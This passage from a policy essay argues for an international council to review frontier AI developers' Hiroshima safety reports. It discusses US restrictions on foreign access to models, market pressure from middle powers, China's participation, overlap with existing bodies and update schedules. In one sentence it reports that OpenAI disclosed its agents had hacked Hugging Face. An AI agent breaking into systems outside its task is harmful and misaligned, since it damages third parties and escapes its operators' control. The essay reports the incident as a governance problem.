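The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that in June Trump cited national security in telling Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most advanced models. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days that month. These were presumably the two that Semafor names, Mythos and Fable.

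A council would struggle to test a model that its Canadian, Japanese or French reviewers are not allowed to use. Officials might also treat detailed test records as restricted. These restrictions are a serious obstacle for Canada's technology stability board, which would depend on such tests, but they matter less for a review council, which would mostly read documents. If a review needed restricted evidence, American members could read it on the others' behalf. The G7 has discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use the restricted models for cyber defence. Governments could ask for the scheme to include a council's reviewers.

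The June episode also gave other countries a reason to want common standards, because it showed them how suddenly they could lose access. Lehane's remarks suggest that OpenAI saw standards partly as a way to prevent such sudden losses. A US government worried about who uses American models might accept outside review more readily if it came with agreed security rules.

The United States was already reluctant to join international AI initiatives in February 2025, when it and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China supported, according to DW (2025). But American companies don't always follow their government. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris call in November, although the US government did not. A council could therefore include the main American developers even if the United States stayed away, unless the administration pressed them to withdraw.

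### Companies that leave

A voluntary council can't stop a company from withdrawing, and companies already choose which schemes to join. Of the six companies that signed the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris call. If a council published harsh reviews, a company could point to its auditor under the accord and say it already had enough scrutiny.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose a tougher approach, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with EU members, could make access to their combined markets depend on agreed safety requirements, including tests before release and independent audits. Taking part in a council's reviews could be another condition, and few companies would give up all of those markets to avoid a critical report.

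The threat to close a market may not be believable. In June, foreign users were the ones who lost access and worried about getting it back. A government whose hospitals and banks rely on an American model would hurt them by banning it, and the company would know that. The threat would be more convincing if it applied to new purchases rather than systems already in use, and if many countries made it at once. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to agree on a common agenda for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. More than 30 political leaders have already endorsed closer coordination and an international AI agency, but that is a much smaller step than closing a market.

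### China

China is in neither the G7 nor the OECD, and its developers can't file Hiroshima reports under the current eligibility rules for countries. In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the Korean university KAIST, describes the wider problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries would gain from restraint, but each fears that the other would use a pause to get ahead. He cites Stanford's finding that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026.

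This objection is strong against a pause but weaker against a council, which would not ask any company to slow down. An American developer that answered a council's questions would lose some staff time and perhaps be embarrassed. Chinese developers would gain little from reading the answers, provided that reviewers kept dangerous details out of them. Western companies could still complain that it is unfair for them to face public criticism that their Chinese rivals escape. A council could reduce this unfairness by reviewing what Chinese developers publish, as the AI Safety Index already does. It could do so without Beijing's permission, though it would get fewer replies to its questions.

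China might also join later. Lee points out that it recently issued the third version of its AI safety governance framework, and thinks its concern for social stability gives it reasons to control AI. In September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, although Trump then played down the idea of much further cooperation. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that little trust is necessary and proposes a pact built on shared warning signs and brakes that each side can enforce. Trager expects both countries to join a standards body, especially if their trading partners do. His precedent is fair, since China belongs to the FATF, the FSB and the OECD-run tax framework. A council hosted at the OECD therefore doesn't have to be limited to OECD members.

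### Too many bodies

A council would add to several existing efforts. The UN and the EU each have a scientific panel, and the G7 has four channels that touch AI security. The accord adds auditors, and the Paris call adds a repository. At a UN Security Council meeting on AI, members worried about intruding on the work of other UN agencies. The IPS Journal article, published after the meeting, complains that sharing responsibility among everyone leaves no one in charge. A frontier developer might reasonably ask why it should explain its testing to a sixth group.

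The complaint that a council would duplicate existing work would be justified if it sent out its own long questionnaire. It could instead start from what a company has already published or filed elsewhere, and ask only about the gaps. If the Paris signatories agree on a standard format, the council should use it, even if its own would be slightly better. The council's main job, judging the Hiroshima reports in public, would not duplicate anyone's work, but another body that set standards or tested models would.

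### Yearly reports and monthly changes

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Narcity. OpenAI's latest Hiroshima report was by then more than a year old, so a council that had carefully reviewed it would have had nothing useful to say about the incident. The company might also have replaced the model before the council finished its review.

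Short updates between the yearly reports would fix much of this. A frontier developer could file one within, say, 30 days of a major model release, a serious incident that has become public, or a change to its safety framework. The update would list only the answers that had changed. To stop companies from arguing about what counts as a major model, the OECD could make an update due whenever a developer publishes the report that California already requires with each new frontier model.

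The work would be modest. If five frontier developers each released four such models a year, the council would get 20 updates. Two readers spending half a day each on every update would need 20 working days in total, less than a third of the time needed for a first reading of the yearly reports. Incidents would take longer, because the council would have to ask questions and wait for answers. Trager notes that the FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, so an international body can act quickly when its members are alarmed enough.

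Requiring updates after incidents gives a company another reason to keep an incident quiet if it knows the incident will bring questions from the council. The rule should therefore cover incidents that are already public, whoever revealed them, and leave secret ones to regulators who can demand reports.

Some parts of a report go out of date faster than others. Who can stop a release and whom the safety team answers to may stay the same for years, so a yearly review of those is enough. A verdict on testing should name the model it covers and expire when the company replaces that model.
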